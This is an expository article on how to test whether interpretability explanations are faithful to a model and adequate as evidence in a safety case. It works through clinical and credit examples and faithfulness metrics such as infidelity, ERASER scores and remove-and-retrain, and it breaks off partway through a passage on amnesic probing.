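# Evidence that an interpretability method is faithful to a model and adequate for its purpose in a safety argument

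## What a safety argument claims when it relies on an explanation of a model

An interpretability method is any procedure that produces an explanation, meaning an account of how or why an AI model gives its outputs. An explanation can be a heat map over a medical scan, a ranking of the factors behind a credit decision, a diagram of components inside a network, or a paragraph of text. Safety is one of many reasons people want explanations. Tests can never cover every input that a model will receive in a hospital or on a road, so whoever has to approve the model would also like to know that it reaches its outputs in an acceptable way.

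An explanation helps with that decision only if it matches what the model does. Faithfulness is the extent of this match. An explanation is adequate for its purpose when it is faithful, relevant and usable enough for the particular decision that depends on it. Examining the explanation alone can't establish these properties, so they need separate evidence.

### Safety cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their frameworks for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.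 Safety engineers start the safety case when development starts and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They use the term "paper safety" for a case written only to rubber-stamp a decision.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence is material, such as test results, that establishes facts bearing on the claim. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. Many engineers draw these parts as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard graphical language. The main claim is at the top, smaller claims branch out below it, and each branch should end in evidence. Boxes at the side record the context, meaning what the system is, where it will run and what the engineers have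 assumed. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the argument holds only in this context.

A safety argument that relies on an explanation of a model also relies on the method that produced the explanation. Suppose a hospital's safety case includes the claim that a model detects pneumonia from the lungs in an X-ray, and not from a mark that one ward's machine leaves in the corner of the image. The evidence is a set of heat maps that highlight the lungs. These support the claim only if the highlighted regions actually drive the model's output. That is a further claim, about the interpretability method rather than the model, and it needs its own branch of the argument, because otherwise the claim most in doubt is left as an unstated assumption.

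### Kinds of explanation

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems*, set out what such a branch should contain. They first distinguish models that people can read directly from models that they cannot. A model is transparent if people understand how it actually works, at least at some level or for some part of the process. One test is whether a person could work out the model's outputs from its inputs in a reasonable time. A short decision tree passes this test, but a neural network with millions of parameters does not, so anyone who wants to understand the network needs a post-hoc explanation, which is made after training.

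Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the model flagged a particular scan, while a global explanation accounts for the model as a whole. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of both. LIME, a local method, runs the model on small variations of one input and fits a simple model to the results, so the simple model imitates the complex one only near that input. Model extraction, a global method, trains one simple model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the complex one across all inputs.

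According to Ward and Habli, transparency gives a faithful picture of a model, while post-hoc explanations are often approximate or incomplete. But Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers had treated those weights as a record of which words influenced the model's output, but later studies cast doubt on this. Jia and colleagues point out that even a simple model, such as a decision tree or a regression, becomes hard to follow once it has more input features than a person can keep in mind.

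### The argument pattern

An argument pattern is a reusable template for part of a safety case, with blanks for the details of a particular system. Ward and Habli's template starts from the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. "Model", "interpretable" and "context" are all blanks. The model may be a single component or a whole system. The word "interpretable" has to give way to something specific, such as "transparent" or "locally explainable". Before filling in anything, the developers have to settle why the project needs interpretability at all. The claim then breaks down as follows:

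- Right method
  - The method gives the type of explanation that the top claim calls for.
  - The explanation is faithful enough to the model's process.
- Right context
  - Time: people get the explanation when they need it.
  - Setting: they can get at it where they work.
  - Audience: it reaches the people the claim is about.
- Right format: the audience can understand the explanation in the form in which it arrives.

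A method can meet one part of "right method" without meeting the other. If the top claim is that investigators will be able to explain individual accidents, a decision tree that imitates the whole model is the wrong type of explanation, however closely it imitates the model. A heat map for the decision being investigated is the right type but may still be wrong about the model. Ward and Habli ask for a level of fidelity (a measured degree of faithfulness) that suits the context, but they do not specify a number.

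The context branch is more practical. A clinician may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while an explanation after an incident may be enough for an autonomous vehicle. An explanation that only the manufacturer's engineers can produce is no use to a doctor in a clinic. Developers mostly want a global view to help with design, while end users want to understand the decision in front of them.

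In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) describe a common way of building cases of this kind, in which developers state the claim and its basis first, then the argument, and look for evidence last. The order matters because a team that starts with whatever explanation its software produces is likely to fit its claim to that explanation. Paterson and colleagues mention a related danger with templates, which is that people can reuse them where they don't apply.

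A completed template contains only claims, which still need evidence. For that evidence, Ward and Habli name at least three things to evaluate: whether the explanation satisfies the people who receive it and seems appropriate to them, whether it is faithful to the model's actual workings, and whether it is relevant, meaning that it gives the information that matters for the purpose. A good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the others. For example, if investigators want to know why a car failed to brake for a cyclist, a clear and accurate account of how the car recognised a road sign would be faithful but irrelevant.

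### Convincing and unfaithful

People most often confuse satisfaction with faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg call how convincing an explanation is to people its plausibility, and they invented an example to show how much plausibility can differ from faithfulness. In the example, a model answers questions about a text, and an explanation system colours the words that supposedly mattered. The system colours random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.

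Users do well with this system. A coloured noun looks like a reason and a coloured comma does not, so people accept the correct answers and doubt the wrong ones, and their own performance improves. Yet every single explanation is false, because the coloured words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A survey of user satisfaction might well come out in the system's favour, and so would a trial of whether users make better decisions. (Such a trial is still worth running, because it measures usefulness, but it measures only that.)

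Although the example is extreme and no sensible developer would build such a system on purpose, Jacovi and Goldberg observe that any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some of the same effect. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They say the confusion does most harm in cases such as a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge unjustified confidence.

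An explanation can also mislead when its measured fidelity is high. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, start from the finding that an explanation can have high fidelity to an opaque model and still fail to reflect the model's biases. They built a framework for generating misleading explanations and ran a study with domain experts, in which such explanations misled users into trusting a problematic model. This can happen when features are correlated. If a lending model uses applicants' ethnicity, and ethnicity tracks postcode closely in the data, then a simple surrogate model that uses only postcode will agree with the lending model nearly every time, but it will not show the use of ethnicity, which a regulator would want to know about. Ward and Habli cite this work as a warning that methods tuned for fidelity do not capture causal relationships.

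A safety argument does not require an explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find some input on which the explanation and the model disagree. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This fits Ward and Habli's template, which calls for a "suitably" faithful method.

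### The retinal example

Ward and Habli apply their template to a system for diagnosing eye disease. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Its input is an OCT scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina. A segmentation network turns the scan into a tissue map that gives each point one of 15 labels for anatomy, disease or image faults. A classification network takes this map as its input and outputs probabilities for several diagnoses, along with one of four referral suggestions, from "urgent" to "observation only". The system suggested the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients. The two best retina specialists, working from the same scans, had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%.

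Ward and Habli fill in the template by claiming that the logic of the system as a whole is transparent. The audience is the retinal clinicians, who get the map in the clinic with each diagnosis. The format is the map together with the two-step structure, which is familiar to clinicians because they also identify the tissues before they diagnose. Ward and Habli regard the explanation as faithful by definition, because the explanation of the system's logic is that logic itself.

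For the order of the two steps, this is correct. The system does produce a map before it produces a diagnosis, and the classification network has no other input. Each point in the map carries a single label, so the brightness of the original scan cannot reach the diagnosis by some side route. That is a firmer guarantee than any test of a post-hoc explanation can give, because it follows from how De Fauw and colleagues wired the system together. (The full system runs five copies of each network, so a clinician would have to look at five maps to see everything that feeds the result.)

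The guarantee does not cover what happens inside each network. It leaves open why the segmentation network labels one patch as fluid and another as healthy tissue, and which features of the map lead the classification network to "urgent". The classification network might respond to a pocket of fluid, as a specialist would, or to some pattern in the labels for image faults, and the order of the steps would be the same either way. Ward and Habli acknowledge that nobody has interpreted the individual networks. The resemblance to clinical practice deserves more suspicion. It makes the two-step structure easy to understand, which is a point in favour of the format, but it is not evidence that either network works internally as a clinician does.

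An experiment by De Fauw and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They tested the system on scans of 116 patients from a different make of scanner, and the referral error rose to 46.6%. The segmentation network had never been trained on such images, and it labelled the unfamiliar structures as extra layers of retina. The system still drew a map and diagnosed from it, so the explanation that Ward and Habli call faithful by definition was as faithful as before. After the researchers retrained the segmentation network with 152 scans from the new device, leaving the classification network unchanged, the error fell to 3.4%.

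The five copies of the segmentation network produced strongly different maps from the unfamiliar scans, and a clinician who saw them would have had good reason to discard the diagnosis. The two-step design therefore supports the claim that clinicians can catch some failures by eye. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a diagnosis is sound whenever the map looks right, because that depends on what happens inside the classification network. Accuracy figures do not settle the second claim, since De Fauw and colleagues also trained a system that goes straight from scan to referral without a map, and it had the same 5.5% error rate.

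### Looking back and looking ahead

How much a gap like this damages a safety case depends on what the explanation is for. Ward and Habli distinguish two uses: investigators want to know what went wrong in a harmful decision and why, while developers and regulators want to predict and prevent harmful decisions. In *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from the University of York, Ward notes that the priority varies between projects. One project may have a legal duty to explain accidents. Another may be unable to permit any accident, so its priority is a transparent model whose behaviour people can predict.

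The two-step explanation of the retinal system is fairly useful for diagnosing past errors. If the system sends home a patient who needed urgent treatment, investigators can check whether the diseased tissue appears in the maps. If it is missing, the segmentation network is at fault. Otherwise, the classification network is. Investigators would then know which network to repair, though not why it failed. The explanation is less useful for predicting errors. To foresee the trouble with the new scanner, someone would have needed to know what the segmentation network relies on in a scan, which the explanation doesn't cover.

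An inquiry and a prediction therefore need different evidence. An inquiry deals with one known input and output, so an explanation that is faithful for that case may be enough. A prediction has to cover inputs that nobody has seen yet. For this reason, Ward and Habli give global explanations the larger role in assurance before the event, since these allow reasoning about all possible future outcomes. Local explanations can help to predict behaviour in specific situations.

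### What explanations leave undone

Jia and colleagues used explanations in an actual safety argument, and their example shows how much else such an argument needs. In intensive care, doctors must decide when to remove the breathing tube from a patient on a mechanical ventilator. If they remove it too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient remains at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict whether a patient would be ready to have the tube removed within the next hour. A neural network did best, scoring 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, which people can read more directly, scored 0.827. The researchers chose the network and accepted that they would need post-hoc explanations.

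They used these explanations in three places. During training, they traced a wrong prediction for one patient back to the training records that had most influenced it. Three of the 15 most harmful records belonged to patients whose tubes had to be put back in within 48 hours, which helped persuade the team to leave such patients out of the training data. Next, they ranked the 25 input features by their average importance to the network. Sedation level and the oxygen fraction in the inhaled air ranked highest, in line with clinical checklists, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Finally, they looked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction for one patient. It involved five features, which they took as a sign that the prediction was robust for that patient.

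The ranking is the most persuasive of these pieces of evidence and also the one that needs the most care. Clinicians agreed with it, but their agreement is evidence that the network has learned sound medicine only if the ranking is faithful to the network. Jia and colleagues justify their choice of ranking method by its general properties, such as how it handles certain awkward features of neural networks. They report no test of whether the ranking is faithful to this network. The ranking is also an average over all patients, so it can hide a feature that matters a great deal for a few of them.

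Their diagram of the safety argument shows where evidence is missing. The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement, namely that its predictions of readiness are timely. Below it, the branches on data quality and software correctness have no evidence yet, because the study did not cover them in detail. The training branch needs more evidence than the influence analysis provides, and the robustness branch relies on a single patient. More and better explanations would help with the robustness branch but would do little for the software branch, which needs the ordinary methods of safety-critical programming.

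Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations have a valuable role in such a case but are "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". Part of their reason is that a post-hoc explanation only describes the model's behaviour. It may show that the network relies heavily on sedation level, but clinicians have to judge from their own medical knowledge whether it should. Jia and colleagues also do not offer their own case as grounds for using the model on patients, which they write will often require clinical trials and regulatory approval.

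## Testing an explanation by changing the model's inputs

Jia and colleagues ranked sedation level near the top and ethnicity near the bottom, but did not test whether this ranking was true of the ventilator network. The usual test is to change a patient's sedation level, run the network again and measure how far the prediction moves, then do the same with ethnicity. If the ranking is faithful, changing sedation level should move the prediction much further than changing ethnicity.

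A ranking like this is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each part of an input for its influence on the output. Other examples are heat maps that score every pixel of a scan and highlighted words in a text. To test an attribution, researchers work out what it implies about a changed input and compare that with the model's actual output. They don't have to look inside the model, so the test also works on a product that a hospital or bank has bought from someone else. However, researchers have used many different formulas to work out what an attribution implies.

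### Predicting how the output will change

LIME, the local method that imitates a complex model near one input, comes with its own measure of fidelity. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. When the input to a classifier is a message, LIME's variations are shortened versions with random words deleted. The misfit between the classifier and the simple model that imitates it is

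$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $x$ is the original message and $z$ is a shortened version. $f(z)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label being explained, given $z$. The list $z'$ records with ones and zeros which words $z$ still contains. The simple model's prediction, $g(z')$, adds up a weight for each word present, and these weights are the explanation. The factor $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ makes versions close to the original count for more, where $D$ is the distance between $x$ and $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a version's influence falls with distance. LIME looks for a $g$ that has a low loss and uses only a few words, so that a person can read it.

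Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

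The loss is a useful warning because it stays high when no weighted sum can imitate the classifier even near $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the loss along with the explanation. A low loss is harder to interpret because it covers only the neighbourhood that $\sigma$ defines, and reducing $\sigma$ alone lowers the loss by giving less weight to the versions on which the two models differ.

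Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that works for any feature attribution, whichever method produced it:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu_I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

$I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution $\mu_I$ that the tester chooses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. $\Phi(f,x)$ is the list of attribution scores. The product $I^{\top}\Phi(f,x)$ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results, which gives the fall in output that the attribution implies. The actual fall is $f(x)-f(x-I)$. If the attribution implies a fall of 3 and the output falls by 1, the squared error for that change is 4. Infidelity is the average of these squared errors, so zero is perfect.

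Which explanation has the lowest infidelity depends largely on $\mu_I$, the distribution from which the changes are drawn. Yeh and colleagues prove that many existing explanation methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of $\mu_I$. The gradient, which measures how steeply the output responds to each feature, is optimal when the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time. Occlusion, which scores a feature by the effect of removing it, is optimal when each change sets one whole feature to zero. Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a total among contributors, are optimal when the changes set groups of features to zero and the groups are drawn at random from a particular distribution. So if a developer reports that Shapley values came out best, that result may only reflect the choice of changes used in the test.

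An explanation's stability can be measured by the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a set distance. An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score, even though it contains no information about the input. Stability therefore counts as evidence only alongside a measure of fidelity.

### Taking the important parts away, or keeping nothing else

Some explanations are just a selection, such as the sentences in a medical article that supposedly led a model to its conclusion. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, call such a selection a rationale. For their benchmark of seven text datasets they proposed two scores:

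$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model $m$ gives to class $j$, the class it predicted for the full text $x$. The rationale is $r$, and $x\setminus r$ is the text with the rationale deleted. If the model used the rationale, deleting it should make the model much less confident, so high comprehensiveness is good. If the rationale contains enough to support the prediction, the model should stay confident when given only the rationale, so low sufficiency is good, although the name suggests the opposite. For attributions that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues compute each metric with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as the rationale and average the results.

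They also scored words picked at random, because the other scores mean very little without this baseline. On film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, attention weights 0.129 and random words 0.058. On articles about clinical trials, attention weights did no better than chance, scoring −0.002 against −0.001 for random words. In both datasets, attention weights matched the passages people had marked more closely than LIME did, which illustrates the gap between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

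An explanation can pass a test of sufficiency but fail a test of comprehensiveness. Suppose a model has two inputs and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Both inputs are 1, and the explanation attributes the output to the first input alone. We delete an input by setting it to 0. Deleting the second input leaves the output at 1, so the first input is sufficient. Deleting the first input instead also leaves the output at 1, so the explanation fails the test of comprehensiveness.

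| Model | Explanation | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 if either input is 1 | input one | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Outputs 1 if either input is 1 | both inputs | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1 | input one | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

In the first row, the model still outputs 1 when it has only input one, so sufficiency is perfect. It also still outputs 1 when it has only input two, so comprehensiveness is as bad as it can be. Both scores are correct. The explanation "input one" could mean that input one is enough for this output, which is true, or that the output depends on input one, which is false. For the model in the third row, the scores are reversed.

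Under the infidelity measure, the best attribution depends on which inputs the test deletes. If the test deletes one input at a time, the output of the either-or model never falls, so the best attribution gives both inputs a score of zero, as if neither mattered. If the test deletes both inputs at once, the output falls by 1, and any two scores that add up to 1 are perfect.

The difference matters for the hospital's claim about its pneumonia model. Suppose the model reports pneumonia if it detects either signs of disease in the lungs or the mark in the corner of the X-ray. On a scan with both, a heat map that highlights only the lungs would get a perfect sufficiency score, which would falsely reassure the hospital. Comprehensiveness would expose the problem, because the model would still report pneumonia with the lungs blanked out.

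### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

That last test has a weakness, because an X-ray with the lungs blanked out is unlike the ordinary X-rays the model was trained on. The model's output may change more because the image is unfamiliar than because information is missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average colour cut an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the images, but the first classifier had not been trained to use it in that form.

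This can distort the scores in both directions. An unfaithful heat map can get a high comprehensiveness score if deleting the irrelevant pixels it highlights disrupts the model's prediction. A faithful rationale can get a bad sufficiency score if the few remaining words make such an odd text that the model's confidence drops sharply. A faithful heat map can also get a bad comprehensiveness score, for example if the deletion leaves a grey patch in the object's shape, which the model recognises.

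Someone who wants good scores can exploit this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) tests a procedure that games the two ERASER scores and includes a detector for the kind of input being scored. On the clinical trial articles, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing the model's predictive performance. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, so an assessor who saw only that final score would have taken random words for a good explanation.

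Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy, under the name remove-and-retrain. The method under test first ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. The researchers replace the top-ranked fraction of each image with an average colour, train a new model from scratch on the damaged images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test set. They repeat this for fractions from 10% to 90%, with five training runs each. The new model has seen such damage throughout its training, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels carried information. For comparison they included a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the model at all. (Other researchers look for the same fault by randomising a model's weights and seeing whether its heat maps change.)

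Three popular methods, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, appeared to work without retraining but did worse than the random ranking on every dataset once the model was retrained. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

It's less clear what remove-and-retrain shows about a particular model, because the test replaces that model with new ones. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the test is better evidence about the key features of the dataset than about the model being explained. Hooker and colleagues' demonstration illustrates this, though they present it as an argument for retraining. They built artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Deleting those 12 features without retraining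 quickly ruined accuracy, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy didn't fall until they began deleting the four informative features, which correctly showed that the ranking was bad.

But the formula for the data adds the same random disturbance, in different proportions, to all 16 features. A model trained on all of them can use the 12 "useless" ones to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Such a model does depend on those 12 features, so the test without retraining was right about that model. The ranking was wrong about where the information is in the data, but a safety case for one particular network needs to establish which features that network depends on.

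Retraining has other problems. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions, both in the original test and in a variant called ROAD. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. Remove-and-retrain is therefore reasonable evidence for choosing among explanation methods, but weak evidence that a given heat map is faithful to the network that will be used on patients.

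### Opposite rankings from the same model

The measures can contradict one another even when none of the inputs are unnatural. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that for any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, there are two explanations of the same output that the measures rank in opposite orders.

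The proof is a single example. A model has four inputs, all set to 1, and gives a score of 20. Deleting an input means setting it to 0. Deleting the first, second, third or fourth input alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Infidelity is measured on these single deletions. Of the other two measures, one deletes the two inputs with the highest attribution scores, and the other keeps only those two.

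| Attribution scores | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | one and two | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | two and three | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | three and four | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations ranks best on one measure. The first gives the exact effect of deleting each input on its own, so its infidelity is zero. But its sufficiency is the worst of the three, because inputs one and two alone give a score of only 1. Deleting inputs three and four leaves only inputs one and two, so the third explanation has the best comprehensiveness. The model is also an ordinary one, since adding an input never lowers its score and dividing all the numbers by 20 would turn the score into a probability. The example doesn't show how often real models produce such reversals in ranking.

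Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices that every such measure contains. The first is the comparisons, meaning which changed inputs the model will receive. The assessment rule then settles what counts as a good response to one of them, and the aggregation combines the assessments into one number. They write this as

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega;s)\big]$$

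where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score for the output being explained. $\omega$ is one comparison, drawn from the distribution $\nu_{x,e}$. The assessment rule is $\ell_{x,e}$, the aggregation is $\mathcal{A}$, and $\Sigma$ stands for the three choices together. They rewrite eight published measures in this form, each in a way that keeps its original ranking of explanations. Five of them look like this:

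| Measure | Comparisons | A good response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes from a chosen distribution | the score changes by the predicted amount | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of features reset to a baseline | groups with higher attribution totals cause larger falls | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the rationale deleted | the score falls | a single comparison |
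| Sufficiency | everything but the rationale deleted | the score stays high | a single comparison |
| Insertion | a blurred image with pixels restored in order of importance | the score recovers early | average |

Remove-and-retrain doesn't fit, because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most of this disagreement arises because the measures test different claims, not because of measurement error. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for example, can disagree without either being wrong. Under all eight measures, an explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model's behaviour is true. But an attribution or a list of words does not state its own claim, so users have to decide what it claims based on how they intend to use it. On this view, a developer should ask which measure suits the intended use rather than which is correct in general.

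### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues examined the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, to find out how far a real use can settle the choices. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require each notice to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to the official interpretation, these reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any principal reason. In effect, the law requires the explanation to be faithful. The notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination, since a lender that could give an innocuous reason could hide its use of a protected characteristic. They are also meant to help applicants see where they fell short and correct errors in their records.

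Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons given in the notice, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of an approved reference applicant. It switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect on the predicted risk of default. These averages, a form of Shapley value, add up to the difference in predicted risk between the two profiles. The notice names the factors with the largest averages.

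The procedure doesn't present itself as a measure of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, it ranks them exactly as this measure would:

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D\sim\kappa}\big(\Delta_D,\ q_D\big)$$

$D$ is a random group of factors, drawn from a distribution $\kappa$ that favours very small and very large groups. $\Delta_D$ is the fall in the applicant's risk score (the log-odds of default) when the factors in $D$ are reset to their reference values, and $q_D$ is the share of the notice's factors that belong to $D$. $\mathrm{Corr}$ is the correlation between $\Delta_D$ and $q_D$ across the possible groups. A notice does well if resetting more of its factors tends to lower the risk score more.

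The legal setting gives good grounds for choosing a reference applicant who only just qualified for approval. In a notice, the lender explains why it refused an application that it could have approved, so the comparison should be with someone who met the standard for approval. Applicants trying to qualify also learn more from a comparison with a borderline approval than with an outstanding one. One example in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the law supports a borderline reference without requiring it. Nair and colleagues' procedure would allow such a reference, but their own illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

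How to treat factors that act together is still an open question. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to credit history and 2 to credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

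Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve that case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to matter, as in the either-or model. The law doesn't settle which ranking to use, because a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open and defer justifying the assessment rule and the aggregation to future work. They can therefore defend only part of one of the three choices, even in a setting with a statute, official commentary and a documented purpose.

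### Whether such scores are usable as evidence

Shanklin and colleagues quote two harsher conclusions. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues doubt that faithfulness is a sensible design goal at all, at least for graph neural networks.

Shanklin and colleagues convincingly answer one part of this criticism by arguing that if two measures test different claims, their disagreement doesn't show that either is unreliable. This doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs. A team can have excellent reasons for choosing comprehensiveness and still get a number that mostly reflects how poorly the model handles damaged text, and the three choices don't rule this out. Shanklin and colleagues treat how well a measure works as a separate question from whether it is the right one to use.

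That problem is more serious for some kinds of data than for others. If a tester changes an applicant's credit use to that of a borderline approval, the result usually still looks like a credit application, although some combinations of values may be implausible. The ventilator network's inputs are similar. Photographs, scans and texts are much harder to alter without leaving traces, so the scepticism applies most strongly to them. For the pneumonia model, replacing the lungs in a scan with healthy lungs from another patient's scan would be a better test than painting them grey.

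The obvious substitutes for these scores are no better. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers on pictures that contained shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually indicated the correct answer. Training meant to keep the heat maps on the object improved their average agreement with the object's outline by up to 14 percentage points and average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Neither better-looking heat maps nor more robust models reliably had higher fidelity scores. This doesn't necessarily count against the scores, because a faithful heat map of a model that relies on the corner square should highlight the square. A model's confidence is also a poor substitute. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, studied models that choose among options supplied by the user and found a correlation of at most 0.38,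 in either direction, between a model's confidence in a decision and the fidelity of the explanation.

A score from one of these tests is usable in a safety case if the developers say which claim it tests and why the decision depends on that claim. They should also choose the comparisons, the assessment rule and the aggregation method before they see any results, because there are so many measures that a team can nearly always find one that favours its explanation. They should report a random baseline with the score, and a confidence interval if the score is an average over sampled changes. However, all eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues analysed use only the model's outputs, so two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways would get identical scores for the same explanation. Telling them apart requires interventions on their internal components.

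## Testing an explanation by changing the model's internal components

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The simplest way to study them is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. For the pneumonia model, engineers could record one layer's activations on a few thousand scans, label each scan by whether it has the ward's mark in the corner, and train a probe to predict the label.

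If the probe is right 98% of the time, the layer contains information about the mark, but the network may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have picked up something that accompanies the mark, such as the way that ward positions its patients. A sufficiently flexible probe can even find patterns in noise, so researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. Low accuracy is inconclusive too, because the probe may be too simple to read the information in the form the network stores it.

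To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the network that they make to see what follows. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes what a probe has found:

$$\tilde{h}=h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

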